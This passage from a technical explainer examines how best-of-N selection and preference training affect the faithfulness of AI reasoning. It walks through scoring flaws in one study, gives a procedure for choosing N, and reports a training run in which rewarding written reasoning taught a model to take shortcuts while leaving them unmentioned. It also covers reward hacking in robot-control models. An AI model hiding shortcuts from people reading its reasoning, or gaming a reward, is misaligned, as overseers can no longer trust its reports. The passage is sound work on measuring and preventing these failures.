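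A change in measurement therefore seems much more likely than a change in reasoning. For example, the scoring rule could count a failed request or an unreadable short answer as a difference, and so as a sign of faithfulness. The paper does not report how many requests failed, but it does report an accuracy of 74.3%, which is impossible with 100 problems, so the program must have dropped or miscounted some. The 95% interval for the first score, 0.23 to 0.31, is also too narrow for 100 yes-or-no results, which would give about 0.18 to 0.36.

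Voting can still change how often the returned answer depends on reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is $10. Five chains answered 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, and the vote returned 12. If the short answer was also 10, the rate of disagreement with it was 0.6 across the five chains but 1 for the voted answer.

Voting can also have the opposite effect. Suppose each chain has a 27% chance of giving one particular alternative to the short answer, and otherwise gives the short answer. A majority of five chains would then choose the alternative only 13% of the time. Testers measuring how voting affects faithfulness should therefore score the answer and rationale that the program returns, not the average of all the candidates.

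### The same pressure during training

Ferreira and colleagues also used their reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, they trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring of 10 responses over the lowest-scoring. With the larger reward model, the share of unfaithful BiasQA responses rose from 13.7% to 20.8%. The share was 12.3% when they chose the training examples with the stricter disclosure rule and 10.7% with the simpler one. These figures are more reliable than the question-by-question counts for best-of-N, because the model used greedy decoding both with and without the cue. The smaller reward model did not cause the same rise on BiasQA, where 13.2% of responses were unfaithful after ordinary training.

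Training on a reward can also teach a model to hide its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small non-production training run in which the scoring included the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures describe the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring did not include the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. Best-of-N can also favour answers that don't mention shortcuts, but reducing *N* removes that effect, whereas a habit learned in training remains after the reward is gone.

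### Choosing N and the strength of the reward

A designer can look for the point where further search stops helping by measuring accuracy and faithfulness together:

1. Collect inputs for which the cause of the answer is known, such as scripts with and without a planted opinion. Use a faithfulness test that plays no part in the reward.
2. Generate a large pool of responses, say 64, for every original and changed input, and score them all.
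3. Calculate the accuracy and the faithfulness score that each smaller *N* would give.
4. Plot both against *N*, and stop before accuracy continues to rise while faithfulness falls.
5. Check the chosen setting once on new inputs.

Step 3 does not require generating new text. If a pool contains *M* responses ranked from the lowest reward to the highest, and *N* of them are drawn at random, the response at rank *k* is the best of the draw with probability

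$$\binom{k-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

With four responses and *N* = 2, the probabilities from lowest to highest rank are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The tester multiplies each response's result by its probability and adds the products to get the expected result. The same pool can be used for every *N*.

Suppose the biology grader produces the following results on 200 scripts:

| *N* | Correct grades | Rationales that pass the independent test |
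|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | 78% | 48% |
| 8 | 82% | 50% |
| 16 | 84% | 43% |
| 32 | 85% | 33% |

From *N* = 8 to *N* = 16, accuracy rises by 2 points, but the share of rationales that pass the faithfulness test falls from 50% to 43%. Before giving up those 2 points of accuracy by settling on 8, the school should check that the fall in faithfulness is not chance. If 24 rationales passed at 8 but failed at 16, and 10 did the reverse, the usual approximation for paired results gives a fall of 7 points with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. If the program holds the grade fixed while it searches for a rationale, accuracy will not change with *N*, and the school can plot the average reward instead.

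*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, which automates the search for a peak by calculating the best *N*, or the best reward strength, from a one-time calibration against the true reward. Applying it to faithfulness would require using the scripts with known causes in place of the true reward, and the result would be only as reliable as that test.

For a program that samples from a target distribution, the same plot can show the effect of β, which sets the strength of the reward. The best setting for one algorithm may not suit another. With the vague, faithful and false rationales from the earlier example, exact sampling returns its largest share of faithful rationales, 40%, at β = 0.76, while best-of-6 returns 62%. At β = 0.76, 30% of the sampled rationales are still vague and 30% are already false. The designer should also plot each reward separately,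 because the reward that gives better accuracy may give the lower faithfulness score, as with Drift's two experts.

Softer selection still requires these measurements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The program drew one of 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Across 60 cases with ten repetitions each, this reduced reward hacking only modestly, and no single setting for how strongly to favor high scores was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

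Another remedy lowers the scores of unusual responses, because reward models tend to be less reliable on text unlike their training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtracts a penalty from a response's score when the prediction is poor. With this penalty, quality kept improving as *N* grew. But the penalty might also cause honest rationales to be rejected as unusual, since only 2.7% of single Math Book responses disclosed using the solution.

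If faithfulness falls as soon as *N* exceeds 1, no amount of selection with that reward will help, and the designer needs a different reward.
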